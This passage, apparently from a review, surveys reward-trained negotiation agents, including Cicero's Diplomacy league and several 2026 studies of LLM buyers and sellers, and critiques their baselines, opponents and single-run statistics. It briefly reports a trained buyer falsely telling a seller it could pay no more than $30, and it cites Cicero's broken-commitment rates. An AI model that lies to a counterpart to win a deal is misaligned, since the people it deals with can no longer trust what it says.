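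Reinforcement learning had a narrower role here than in Deal or No Deal. It trained the networks that evaluate positions and suggest orders, using self-play without conversation because simulating the dialogue would have taken too much computation. The language model was not trained on wins and losses, so there was no pressure for it to drift away from English.

The intents did improve the messages. Experts judged unfiltered messages in 126 game situations and found 87 percent of Cicero's consistent with the state of the game and 93 percent consistent with its plan. A model that was given the conversation but neither the board nor the intents scored 62 and 76 percent.

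### Forty league games

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. It played against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program, and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

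Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the score, leaving 74.2 percent for the other six players, an average of about 12.4 percent each. Any player who averages above 25 percent in a seven-player game has "more than double" the average of its opponents. Cicero's score was 1.8 times the even share of 14.3 percent.

Cicero's lead of 11.5 points over an even share is probably not luck. The tournament agents that played 50 games each had standard errors of about 4 points, which suggests a standard error of 4 to 5 points for Cicero's 40 games.

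The league could not show whether Cicero's lead came from its messages or its orders, because it included no version of Cicero that kept the planner but sent no messages. Diplodocus had averaged 26 or 27 percent among people without sending any messages. The players and the game were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they make it plausible that good orders alone could account for Cicero's score.

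### Tactics or persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. In their first experiment, seven copies of Cicero played each other in 180 games. Three of the seven could send messages and four were silent. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary English messages, only the parts of messages that concerned orders, or random messages from old games.

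The type of message made little difference. Order-only messages, the best of the three types, led to an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than random ones, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France led to 2.8 more centres than playing Russia, the median power.

This is decent evidence that copies of Cicero don't need to talk to each other, but weaker evidence about people. The copies share one planner and can probably predict each other well without words, which people cannot. The interval also includes a gain of 0.9 centres, and a player holds only 4.9 on average.

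The second experiment consisted of 24 games. Each had two to four human players, recruited from Diplomacy forums, who knew that programs were playing, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as a strong sign of superhuman strategy.

Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so if every seat had been equally likely to win, some copy of Cicero would have won about 14 of the 24 games. Winning 20 or more would happen by chance about once in a hundred experiments. Cicero's advantage is therefore real, but its total of 20 wins in 24 games exaggerates it. Per seat, Cicero won 20 percent of the time and people at most 6 percent.

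To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their intended orders before any talking, and took Cicero's intended orders from its planner. They counted a message as persuasive if it suggested an order that the receiver had not planned but then gave, and as a broken commitment if it promised an order that the sender did not give.

| Sender and receiver | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
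|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. But they were good at telling which players were programs, and got better at it as the game went on, so some may have ignored Cicero's suggestions because they came from a program. Cicero did not have this handicap in the 2022 league. The broken-commitment figures are less reliable, because only about half of the messages the software flagged were real cases of broken commitments.

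People also suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4 percent of its messages as lies compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. They reported telling 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to each other. The paper gives these as 3.7 and 0.6 percent of all the messages people sent, a sixfold difference. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Lies made up about 5.3 percent of the messages to Cicero and 2.0 percent of those to other people, so people lied to Cicero a little under three times as often.

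Cicero's success seems more likely to come from its tactics than from its messages. This still needs to be tested by having Cicero play against people with its messages restricted. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 such games, enough to detect only a very large effect.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert who helped develop Cicero, describes in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) strategies in which Cicero exploited features of the communication phase. Zijlstra also recalls that Diplodocus often gave up areas that people would think vital in order to push into ones that were easier to defend, so staying close to human play in training did not stop it from finding unfamiliar plans. These are one expert's observations and do not measure how much the dialogue contributed to the score.

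### Language models since 2025

Newer tests have mostly replaced purpose-built agents with general language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned one to play without messages and tested it against six copies of one opponent at a time, from a pool that included Cicero. It scored 23.0 percent and won 22.3 percent of games outright. All the agents played without search, so Cicero lacked the planning that had helped it so much in the league. The study compared the model with the full Cicero separately.

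*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets language models play the full game, including messages, without special training. Larger models did best, though smaller ones played adequately. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) mostly used two to five agents instead of seven, which changes both the even share and the game itself, since with only two players neither has anyone to ally with.

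*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) argues that many studies emphasise how games end and neglect the dialogue. It uses a language model to label the tactics in messages and relates those tactics to success in the game.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks at how messages change while language models learn from reward. The trends it proposes include more explicit exchanges, in which an agent offers a specific concession for a specific commitment, and more formal non-aggression pacts. These may be signs of better negotiating, or they may be habits that work because the training partners have picked them up too, as DORA's did. Telling the difference would require games with unfamiliar players.

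## Language models trained to bargain in 2026

General-purpose language models already write fluent messages, so researchers can now train a negotiator without a planner or human dialogues. They give the model a budget, let it haggle and reward it based on the price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer this way in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. (This is not the team of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who trained against resisting partners on Craigslist data.) Their buyer earned nearly twice the reward of GPT-5.4, the best buyer in their tests without this training. All the sellers were also language models, and the buyer's reward fell by almost half against a seller it had not trained against.

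### A budget, a hidden cost and a price

The buyer and seller bargain over one of 930 products from Amazon, 802 for training and 128 for testing. Both sides see the list price, but only the buyer knows its budget and only the seller knows its cost. Each message contains private reasoning, a line of dialogue and a formal action such as an offer of $30, so software can read the prices without interpreting the conversation. The buyer can send at most six messages.

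Both sides started as the same model, Qwen3-30B, and only the buyer learned. The software intercepted any seller message that broke the seller's cost limit, so the buyer could not profit from a seller that forgot its own costs. When the two sides agree on a price, the buyer's reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the price. The reward is therefore the share of the bargaining range that the buyer keeps. A negotiation without a deal earns 0. An offer above the budget, or a message in the wrong format, ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

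In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that listed for $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it offered $56 as its stated maximum, and the seller accepted, for a reward of 0. The trained model offered $10, then $25, then $30, which the seller accepted, for a reward of $26 / 32.76 = 0.79$.

The trained buyer also falsely told the seller that it could go no higher than $30, when it had $26 left. The lie did not affect its reward, just as the Craigslist seller's reward was not affected when it contradicted itself about a scratch.

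The seller answered the $10 offer by saying it could not go below $30, which was nearly $7 above its real cost. A buyer that simply offered $30 in response would probably have got the same deal one message earlier.

When the buyer's budget is lower than the seller's cost, the buyer should walk away. Liu and colleagues say the penalty for a deal in these cases ranges from −1 to 0, but by their formula it is always −1. The seller never sells below cost, so the buyer overspends by at least the gap between budget and cost. With a budget of $40 and a cost of $50, a price of $50 gives −1 and a price of $60 gives −2, which the training code cuts off at −1. The buyer can still learn to walk away, but it can't learn that some bad deals are worse than others.

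### Four phases of training

Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The buyer negotiated eight times over the same product, and training made the words of its better attempts more likely and those of its worse attempts less likely. The 2017 Deal or No Deal training instead compared each dialogue with a running average. Each GRPO step used 64 products, or 512 negotiations, and training took 60 steps, for a total of about 30,700 negotiations.

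The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases:

1. **Steps 0 to 12.** The untrained model opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, and its share of the range rose.
2. **Steps 12 to 20.** The opening offers reached their lowest point, and the seller kept refusing them. Conversations grew longer, the deal rate fell to its minimum and the reward stopped rising.
3. **Steps 20 to 30.** The buyer opened slightly higher, and the deal rate recovered.
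4. **Steps 30 to 60.** The opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed near 90 percent.

The reward was flat during the deadlock because a few excellent deals can produce the same average reward as many mediocre ones. For example, a buyer that takes 90 percent of the range in 40 percent of its negotiations averages 0.36, and so does a buyer that takes 40 percent of the range in 90 percent of them. Training then favors neither strategy, and the reward stays flat until the buyer finds a better one.

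Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to "advanced persuasion". This is possible, but the buyer's prices and sentences changed together, and no experiment separates their effects. The researchers could have kept the trained buyer's prices and replaced its talk with a fixed phrase such as "I offer $25". If the seller had still given way, the prices would have been responsible. The talk in the cologne example consists of stock haggling lines, and in a similar test on copies of Cicero, the content of the messages made little difference. The buyer may instead have learned how low it could go with this particular seller, which never changed during training.

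Liu and colleagues also don't say how many times they ran the training, so the four phases may be typical or may come from a single run.

### Familiar and unfamiliar sellers

The main test consisted of four negotiations on each of the 128 held-out products, against the same kind of seller as in training. Liu and colleagues then replaced the seller with GPT-5.4. In three further tests, they instructed the seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. The figures below come from the study's appendix.

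| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward | Trained buyer: deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.77 | 0.40 | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 75% | 91% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | 77% | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.23 | 73% | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.03 | 40% | 7% |

Both buyers closed 92 percent of their negotiations with the familiar seller, so the trained buyer's lead came entirely from better prices. It kept 84 percent of the range on average per deal, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.4.

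The untrained version of the same 30-billion-parameter model earned 0.01. It would have earned about 0.18 from its deals alone, but penalties, mostly for offers above its budget, cancelled nearly all of that. Roughly a fifth of the gain from 0.01 to 0.77 therefore came from following the rules, and the rest came from closing more deals at better prices.

With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by 47 percent. GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller, and the GPT-5.4 buyer's reward fell by 55 percent, so the drop alone doesn't show that the trained buyer had adapted too closely to its training partner. Stronger evidence is that the trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92 to 75 percent, while the GPT-5.4 buyer and the other strong untrained models closed about as many deals as before. The trained buyer pushed GPT-5.4 too hard because it had learned how hard it could push a different seller.

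Liu and colleagues define the buyer's share of the range as an average over agreed deals only, but their published results for this test give the trained buyer's share and its reward as the same number, 0.4081, with the same standard error. If the share covered only agreed deals, the reward would be about 0.31, because a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing.

For every buyer in the appendix table, the reward equals the share minus the rate of offers above budget, to within about 0.01. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, for example, has a share of 0.161, an over-budget rate of 1.6 percent and a reward of 0.146. These numbers fit only if the share in this table counts failed negotiations as zero, which the appendix doesn't state. The trained buyer never went over budget here, so its share and reward are equal. On agreed deals it kept about $0.408 / 0.75 = 54$ percent of the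 range, and GPT-5.4 kept about 20 percent.

The cost of a failed negotiation matters much less here than on the Craigslist data, where the winner depended on it. If each failure cost the buyer $c$, measured as a fraction of the bargaining range, the trained buyer would average $0.408 - 0.25c$ and GPT-5.4 would average $0.182 - 0.086c$. GPT-5.4 comes out ahead only if $c$ is above about 1.4. For the cologne, that means losing the deal would have to cost the buyer more than about $45 on top of the missed savings.

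The pattern reverses with the unyielding seller, where the trained buyer leads because it closes more deals. Its reward is still low, at 0.12, and it failed to buy in six out of ten negotiations. In the main text, Liu and colleagues describe its share of the range as more than eight times that of the best untrained model, but the appendix's figures give a ratio of about four. GPT-5.4's reward with the insulting seller also differs between the main text and the appendix, at 0.13 in one and 0.23 in the other, though the trained buyer leads with either figure.

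### What a scripted buyer would add

The study compared the trained buyer only with untrained language models, not with rule-based buyers, supervised buyers or people. Its results therefore show that training on reward greatly improved the model, but not that bargaining with these sellers takes much skill.

A scripted concession rule would be a cheap way to find out. A common kind fixes the buyer's offers in advance:

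$$\text{offer}_k = p_0 + (L - p_0)\left(\frac{k-1}{n-1}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the opening offer, $L$ the buyer's limit, $n$ the number of offers it can make and $k$ the number of the current offer. The buyer concedes little until late in the negotiation if $\beta$ is below 1, and makes most of its concessions early if $\beta$ is above 1.

For the cologne, a buyer with $\beta = 0.6$ that opens at $10 and can make six offers up to its $56 budget would offer $10, $13, $20, $30, $42 and $56. The seller refused $25 and accepted $30, so this rule might well have closed at its fourth offer, for about the same reward as the trained buyer. With $\beta = 2$, the second offer would be about $31, more than the $30 the seller had said it needed. One example is weak evidence, but a rule that ignores everything the seller writes could evidently do well against a seller like this one.

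If such a rule scored 0.7 against the familiar seller, the trained buyer's 0.77 would look like a small improvement on a simple rule, and GPT-5.4's 0.40 would mostly reflect how badly untrained models bargain. If the rule scored 0.3, the trained buyer would have learned something a fixed schedule can't do. The test with GPT-5.4 as the seller would be even more informative, since a schedule that works well against one seller may work poorly against another.

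Liu and colleagues had a candidate available in OG-Narrator, a buyer from the comparison described earlier. It generates offers with a fixed procedure and uses a language model only to write the messages. Xia and colleagues built it in the same 2024 study from which Liu and colleagues took their product data.

Scripted rules also trade off price against reaching a deal. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) compares five of them over 105,000 simulated negotiations. The rule with $\beta = 0.6$ reached agreement in 66.0 percent of negotiations and had a savings score of 0.722, while the rule with $\beta = 2$ reached agreement in 72.3 percent and had a score of 0.636. If the scores cover only agreed deals, the two rules' average savings over all negotiations are almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.46.

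*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* comes closest to a direct contest between the two approaches, using a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers negotiate prices in parallel, and a matching procedure then decides who does business, so an agent can agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival. Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest conventional programs and won none. One of those programs calculates its best offer, and the other imitates a stronger negotiator. One of the nine models failed mostly because it kept hitting a 90-second time limit.

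Policies trained on reward had mixed results in the same market. One small policy, trained only in isolated negotiations, tied for first place among carriers when supply and demand were balanced. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, its share of successful matches fell from 62 to 16 percent. Another policy, trained against rivals, kept its match rate above 91 percent. As a shipper, though, it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three market conditions because its inputs in the tournament differed from those in training. None of these entrants was a language model trained on reward, so how Liu and colleagues' buyer would have done there is unknown.

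### Imitation first, then reward

Bergemann and colleagues published a related study in the same month that includes a supervised stage, which Liu and colleagues' study lacks. They trained two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to play both buyer and seller. The models first imitated negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. They then trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1.

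The table shows results against GPT-4.1 in cases where a worthwhile deal existed. The surplus is the gap between the two sides' limits, and the share of it is calculated from agreed deals only.

| Model and role | Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion buyer | Share of surplus | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14-billion seller | Share of surplus | 39.4% | 51% to 68% | 40.2% |
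| 14-billion seller | Deal rate | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

(The range in the second row is the spread across price groups for sellers of both sizes.) After imitation training, the models held out for better terms, and in most settings they closed fewer deals as a result. Reward training reversed both changes, leaving the models within two percentage points of where they had started on most measures. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the two stages have opposite effects.

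Multiplying the share by the deal rate gives the portion of all available surplus that a seller captured. For the 14-billion-parameter seller, this was about 38 percent before training. It fell to at most 34 percent after imitation, because half of the seller's negotiations failed, and rose to 40 percent after reward training. So reward training improved on imitation for this seller, which had been losing too many deals by holding out for a good price.

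The smaller buyer, by contrast, did better when training stopped after supervised imitation. Imitation raised both its deal rate, from 53.5 to 69.8 percent, and its share, so the surplus it captured rose from 12 to 28 percent. After reward training, it would have captured only 20 percent even if every negotiation had ended in a deal.

Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward, which gives nothing for walking away and so pushes the models to close a deal. That can't be the whole explanation, since Liu and colleagues also gave nothing for a failed negotiation and their buyer became far more demanding. Two other differences could matter. Bergemann and colleagues trained against a stronger opponent and penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, while Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against a seller that was no stronger and applied no such penalty. Neither team varied these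 choices, so the cause remains unclear.

The two reward schemes differ more clearly in negotiations where no worthwhile deal is possible. Bergemann and colleagues gave zero both for sensibly walking away and for selling below the seller's limit. In such negotiations, their smaller seller accepted a losing price from o3-mini, a model it had not bargained with in training, 4 percent of the time before training, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reward training. Liu and colleagues used a −1 penalty, and their buyer almost stopped going over budget within the first few training steps.

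The study also includes a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five untrained general models. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest seller by far, opening at about three times its cost while the others opened at about twice theirs. It also closed deals in 95.6 percent of its negotiations, the highest rate of any seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and did worst on both price and deals closed. An extreme opening apparently does little harm when the other side is a language model, whereas people often walked away from stubborn agents in Deal or No Deal. Training against language models may therefore teach an agent that stubbornness is safer than it is with people.

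### Sellers of four sizes

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (October 2026), Tabacof and Joglekar used stronger general models as opponents than were available when Liu and colleagues ran their tests. They trained seller models of four sizes against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against two buyers not used in training, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

Their sellers negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain is the other's loss. On others, each side has private preferences, so a trade can help both. A seller scores 0 for the worst possible contract, 1 for the best and −0.3 for no deal. The team trained each seller at two learning rates, and every seller played the same 1,152 test negotiations.

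| Seller's size (parameters) | Untrained | Trained, lower rate | Trained, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 12 billion | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 31 billion | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

These gains are real but much smaller than those of Liu and colleagues. The scales differ, and Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers had less room to improve because they already negotiated reasonably well before training.

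The trained 12-billion-parameter seller outscored Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which scored 0.52 and 0.50 as sellers, but the same model without training also narrowly outscored them. Beating a leading general model is therefore weak evidence for a training method unless the untrained version of the same model lost to it. The untrained model did lose in the study by Liu and colleagues, earning 0.01 as a buyer while GPT-5.4 earned 0.40.

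Testing against two new buyers also showed that one seller was weaker than its overall score suggested. Tabacof and Joglekar trained another copy of the smallest model at ten times the original learning rate. It scored 0.05 above the untrained model overall, but it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra, a relative of the models it had trained against, than against Claude Sonnet 5. For the other sellers of that size, the gap was at most 0.08. More than nine in ten of its messages also contained stray fragments of the code that records its offers.

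Even the successful sellers changed in fairly simple ways. Before training, the largest model named specific terms in its first message 26 percent of the time. After training at the tripled rate, it almost always opened with specific, ambitious terms and then conceded, reaching final deals worth 0.135 less to it than its opening terms. At the lower rate, about nine tenths of the two larger sellers' gains came out of the buyer's share. That fell to about half at the tripled rate, and the two sides' combined score rose.

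A script could also do much of this. Tabacof and Joglekar list the lack of a scripted seller among their limitations and suggest one that "names a fixed offer and waits for the buyer to accept it". They trained each seller only once, so the differences between neighbouring sizes could partly be due to chance. A July 2026 follow-up by some of the researchers who trained the 30-billion-parameter buyer moved to a market with several buyers but, according to Tabacof and Joglekar, again compared the trained model with larger untrained ones.

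### Guessing what kind of partner this is

*EpiAgent* (2026) gives a 3-billion-parameter language model a guessing step like the one in Yang and colleagues' Craigslist agent. Before each move, the model writes down a guess about the other side, including whether it is patient, balanced or in a hurry, and uses that guess to choose the move.

During training, the model's reward for a guess about its partner depends on how well the guess predicts the partner's next message, and the model gets no feedback on whether the guess was right. If it guesses "in a hurry" and the partner then makes a large concession, that guess gets a higher reward than "patient" would have. The model trains by negotiating with itself, alternating between improving its guesses and improving its moves.

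The developers then froze the model and had it negotiate over Craigslist items with five kinds of agent, including a copy of itself and a version trained on reward without the guessing step. An agent scores 0 if it settles at its own limit and 1 if it reaches its target. The table gives average scores over the five partners.

| Agent | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no training | −0.142 | 0.202 |
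| Trained on reward, no guessing | 0.041 | 0.248 |
| EpiAgent | 0.092 | 0.321 |

EpiAgent did better than plain reward training against every partner in both roles, but the gains were small. As a buyer, it still gave up more than 90 percent of the distance between its target and its limit. The untrained buyer had a negative score because on average it paid more than its limit. Liu and colleagues' untrained model lost most of its reward for the same reason.

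EpiAgent's score seems to depend on what it guesses. Its score as a buyer against the prompted model fell from 0.160 to 0.009 when the researchers replaced its guesses with random ones, and rose to 0.197 when they supplied the right answer. A version that guessed without being trained to guess scored 0.204 as a seller, less than the agent that made no guesses.

The partners were new to EpiAgent only in how they chose their moves. They all ran on the same 3-billion-parameter model and had the same three personalities that EpiAgent had encountered in training. This makes the test harder than negotiating with the training partner again, but much easier than negotiating with a new model or a person.

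Yu, Lee and Feng (2026), in *STRETCH the Boundaries*, tried to keep a model improving by training it on negotiation tasks it proposed itself. The model received the highest reward for proposing tasks at which it succeeded about half the time. On the Craigslist data, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 33 percent before training to 79 percent after, compared with 72 percent for the best rival method. GPT-4o-mini played the seller and helped judge the results. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have adapted to GPT-4o-mini's behavior and that tests with people or other simulators are still needed.

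### Bargaining with people

None of the models trained to bargain in these five studies negotiated with a person. Two recent studies mentioned earlier compared language models with people at bargaining, one with chips and one with cases from business courses, but they tested general models that had not been trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gives some idea of what might change with human partners. In a negotiation where the seller's limit was $225,000, people opened close to the middle of the bargaining range and settled there, at about $230,000. They tended to hold a position for a while and then concede in a burst. The language-model buyers all opened at $225,000, and several models playing the seller revealed their limit early, against their instructions.

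A buyer trained against such sellers can learn to make a very low offer and wait for the seller to reveal the lowest price it will accept, as happened with the cologne. People who keep their limit to themselves would give the buyer less information, and its low opening offers might annoy them. This is a guess, though, and the buyer might do better against people than expected here, since people also make mistakes under pressure.

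A test with human sellers could be small. The standard errors against the GPT-5.4 seller suggest that individual rewards have standard deviations of about 0.33 for the trained buyer and 0.16 for the GPT-5.4 buyer. If the lead of 0.23 held with human sellers, about 21 negotiations per buyer would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Human sellers are probably more varied, but about 85 negotiations per buyer would be enough even if the standard deviations doubled.

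## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, a program learned from reward, usually against simulated partners, and its designers then compared its results with those of people or older programs. The table describes the agent with the best-known result in each case.

| Case | Opponent in training | Opponent in testing | What the baseline could learn | Measure | Games or dialogues | Training runs | People |
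|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catan, 2015 (Cuayáhuitl and colleagues) | Three random, rule-based or supervised traders | The same three types | Offers, but not replies | Win rate | 10,000 per pairing | One per training opponent | No |
| Catan, after practice in a small game (Efstathiou and Lemon) | One simulated trader that accepts everything | Three rule-based players | Nothing | Win rate | 10,000 | One per policy | No |
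| Catan with people, 2017 (Keizer and colleagues) | Three supervised traders | One person facing three copies of the agent | Offers, but not replies | Human win rate | 11 | One | Yes |
| Deal or No Deal, 2017 (Lewis and colleagues) | A frozen imitation model | The same model, then people | The whole dialogue | Points, agreement rate | Not given for people | One | Yes |
| Craigslist, 2018 (He and colleagues) | A frozen supervised partner | People | Moves and prices | Utility, agreement rate, human-likeness | Not given | One per reward | Yes |
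| Diplomacy, 2022 (Cicero) | Copies of itself, without messages | People in an online league | No baseline program in the league | Sum-of-squares score | 40 | One | Yes |
| Amazon products, 2026 (Liu and colleagues) | A fixed seller that started as the same model | That seller, GPT-5.4 and three difficult personalities | Nothing about this task | Share of the bargaining range | 512 with the familiar seller | Not stated | No |

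None of the studies reports a second run of its main agent from a different random start. The studies differ much more in their baselines. The baseline could learn as much as the reward-trained agent only in Deal or No Deal and the Craigslist study, and in both the reward-trained agent closed fewer deals with people than the baseline did.

### Five choices that move a result

Changing the opponents can change which agent looks better. Gray and colleagues tested two Diplomacy agents, each alone against six copies of DipNet, the supervised agent from 2019. DipNet's reinforcement learning version scored 18.9 percent and their own imitation policy scored 20.2 percent, both above the even share of 14.3 percent. When these two agents played each other, the imitation policy scored 7.5 percent alone against six reinforcement learning agents, and the reinforcement learning agent scored 10.5 percent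 alone against six imitation policies. The lone agent scored below the even share in both matchups, as with DORA and SearchBot.

The strength of the baseline matters just as much. In the freight market of *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, the nine language models won none of their 36 comparisons with the two strongest rivals. Against the weakest, a program with a simple concession schedule, they won 4 of 18 and lost 10. A study that tested only the weakest rival could have truthfully reported that some language models beat a rule-based negotiator.

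Two of those four wins also depended on how the researchers scored failed deals. In one, the language model that kept hitting its time limit found a customer on one day in 40, and each day without a customer scored 0. It beat its rule-based rival because the rival found a customer every day and lost about $61 a day. On Craigslist, the ranking of the stubborn agent and the hybrid reversed once the penalty for a failed negotiation exceeded 0.09.

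Scores in Diplomacy also depend on how draws are counted. Some hosts on webDiplomacy use draw-size scoring instead of the sum of squares, so in a four-way draw each survivor gets 25 percent, however many centres they hold. SearchBot scored 26.6 percent against people, mostly in games with draw-size scoring. When Gray and colleagues rescored all 116 games by sum of squares, the rule SearchBot had trained for, it got 30.9 percent.

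How an agent plays the rest of the game can affect win rates more than how it negotiates. In the 2017 Catan games, better building rules cut people's win rate against the persuasive negotiator from 70.0 to 26.7 percent. The samples were small, but this difference was larger than the difference between any two negotiators with the same building rules.

Testing an agent against its training partner overstates how well it negotiates. In Deal or No Deal, the reinforcement learning agent scored 7.1 points with its training partner and 4.3 with people, a drop of 2.8. The imitation agent dropped only 0.7, from 5.4 to 4.7. People were harder partners for both agents, but most of the reinforcement learning agent's drop came from having learned to deal with one particular partner.

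### If the researchers had trained the agent again

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from a single random start "an anecdote". Two runs of the same code differ in many ways, including the network's starting weights, the random moves the agent tries, the order in which it revisits stored experience, and small irregularities in the graphics chips' calculations. A negotiator's training partner usually also makes random choices.

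The 2015 Catan study allows a rough estimate of the effect. It trained three networks of the same design, which won 49.49, 53.36 and 50.29 percent of their games against rule-based players. They had trained against different opponents, so the spread includes more than the random start. The average is 51.05 percent and the standard deviation $s$ is 2.04 points. With $n$ runs, the standard error of the average is

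$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{2.04}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.18$$

Three runs give such a poor estimate of the standard deviation that a 95 percent interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual two. The interval runs from 46.0 to 56.1 percent, about five times as wide as it would be if the only variation came from chance in 10,000 games. It is still far above 25 percent, but too wide to rank the three agents.

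More test games would hardly narrow this interval. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $k$ the number of runs, $n$ now the number of games each trained agent plays and $p$ the win rate, then the standard error of the method's average win rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{k\,n}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 2 points and $p$ is about one half. One agent that plays 10,000 games gives a standard error of 2.06 points. Ten agents that play 1,000 games each reduce the standard error to 0.81 points with the same total number of games, but require ten times as much training.

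The formulas work best when results spread evenly around their average, but reinforcement learning often produces a few runs that fail badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting the interquartile mean and a bootstrap interval. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a single disastrous run has little effect on it. To calculate a bootstrap interval, the researcher draws as many runs as there are, with replacement, so that some runs can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages the draw. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of these averages form the interval.

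*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) describes the recommended version as a standardised way to report results. In that version, the researcher draws runs separately for each task, and each run belongs to only one task. A trained negotiator usually meets every type of opponent, so a negotiation study should instead draw whole agents, keeping all of each agent's results together. Otherwise, one lucky training run would count as several independent successes.

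The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of runs. With only three Catan networks, one draw in 27 picks the lowest result all three times. That is 3.7 percent of draws, more than the 2.5 percent that the method cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest result to the highest, 49.5 to 53.4 percent. It is less than half as wide as the interval with the multiplier of 4.3.

It is less clear how many runs are enough. The 2021 paper tested its method by repeatedly drawing small sets from 200 runs. The intervals were good with ten runs but too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with deep Q-learning, the method behind the Catan agent, on a simple navigation task. With ten runs, four kinds of interval missed the true average. It took about 20 runs to get accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 to estimate the average well. The results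 most likely differ because the 2021 paper combined runs from many tasks, while the navigation example had only one. A study of a single negotiation game is more like the navigation example.

Twenty runs would have been practical in 2015, when an agent had about 14,300 weights and trained for some 2,000 games. They would take far more compute with a 30-billion-parameter language model that trains over 30,700 negotiations. That is a good reason to do fewer runs, but a gap of a few points between single runs still doesn't establish a difference between methods.

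### Opponents that other people built

Researchers choose the opponents for their own tests, but in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held since 2010, other teams supply them. The programs exchange formal offers without conversation, so the competition tests bargaining strategy, not language. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*.

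In the main league, a "center" agent bargains with several "edge" agents in turn, and its score depends on the combination of deals. A job hunter who negotiates with several employers, for example, gets the value of the best offer. Seventeen teams entered and twelve reached the final. The top three were:

| Agent | Method | Score as center | Score as edge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | Searches a tree of possible later deals | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
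| SAC Agent | Reinforcement learning | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | Ignores later deals | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

This is decent evidence that an agent trained on reward can compete with programs written by other people. However, SAC Agent concedes over time by a formula, much like the scripted buyer's schedule for the cologne, and the network learns only how fast to concede. The agent also ignored the deals it might make later, which Aydoğan and colleagues regard as a limitation, but it still tied with a program that estimated them. The researchers report no standard errors, so the order of the three could change in a repeat.

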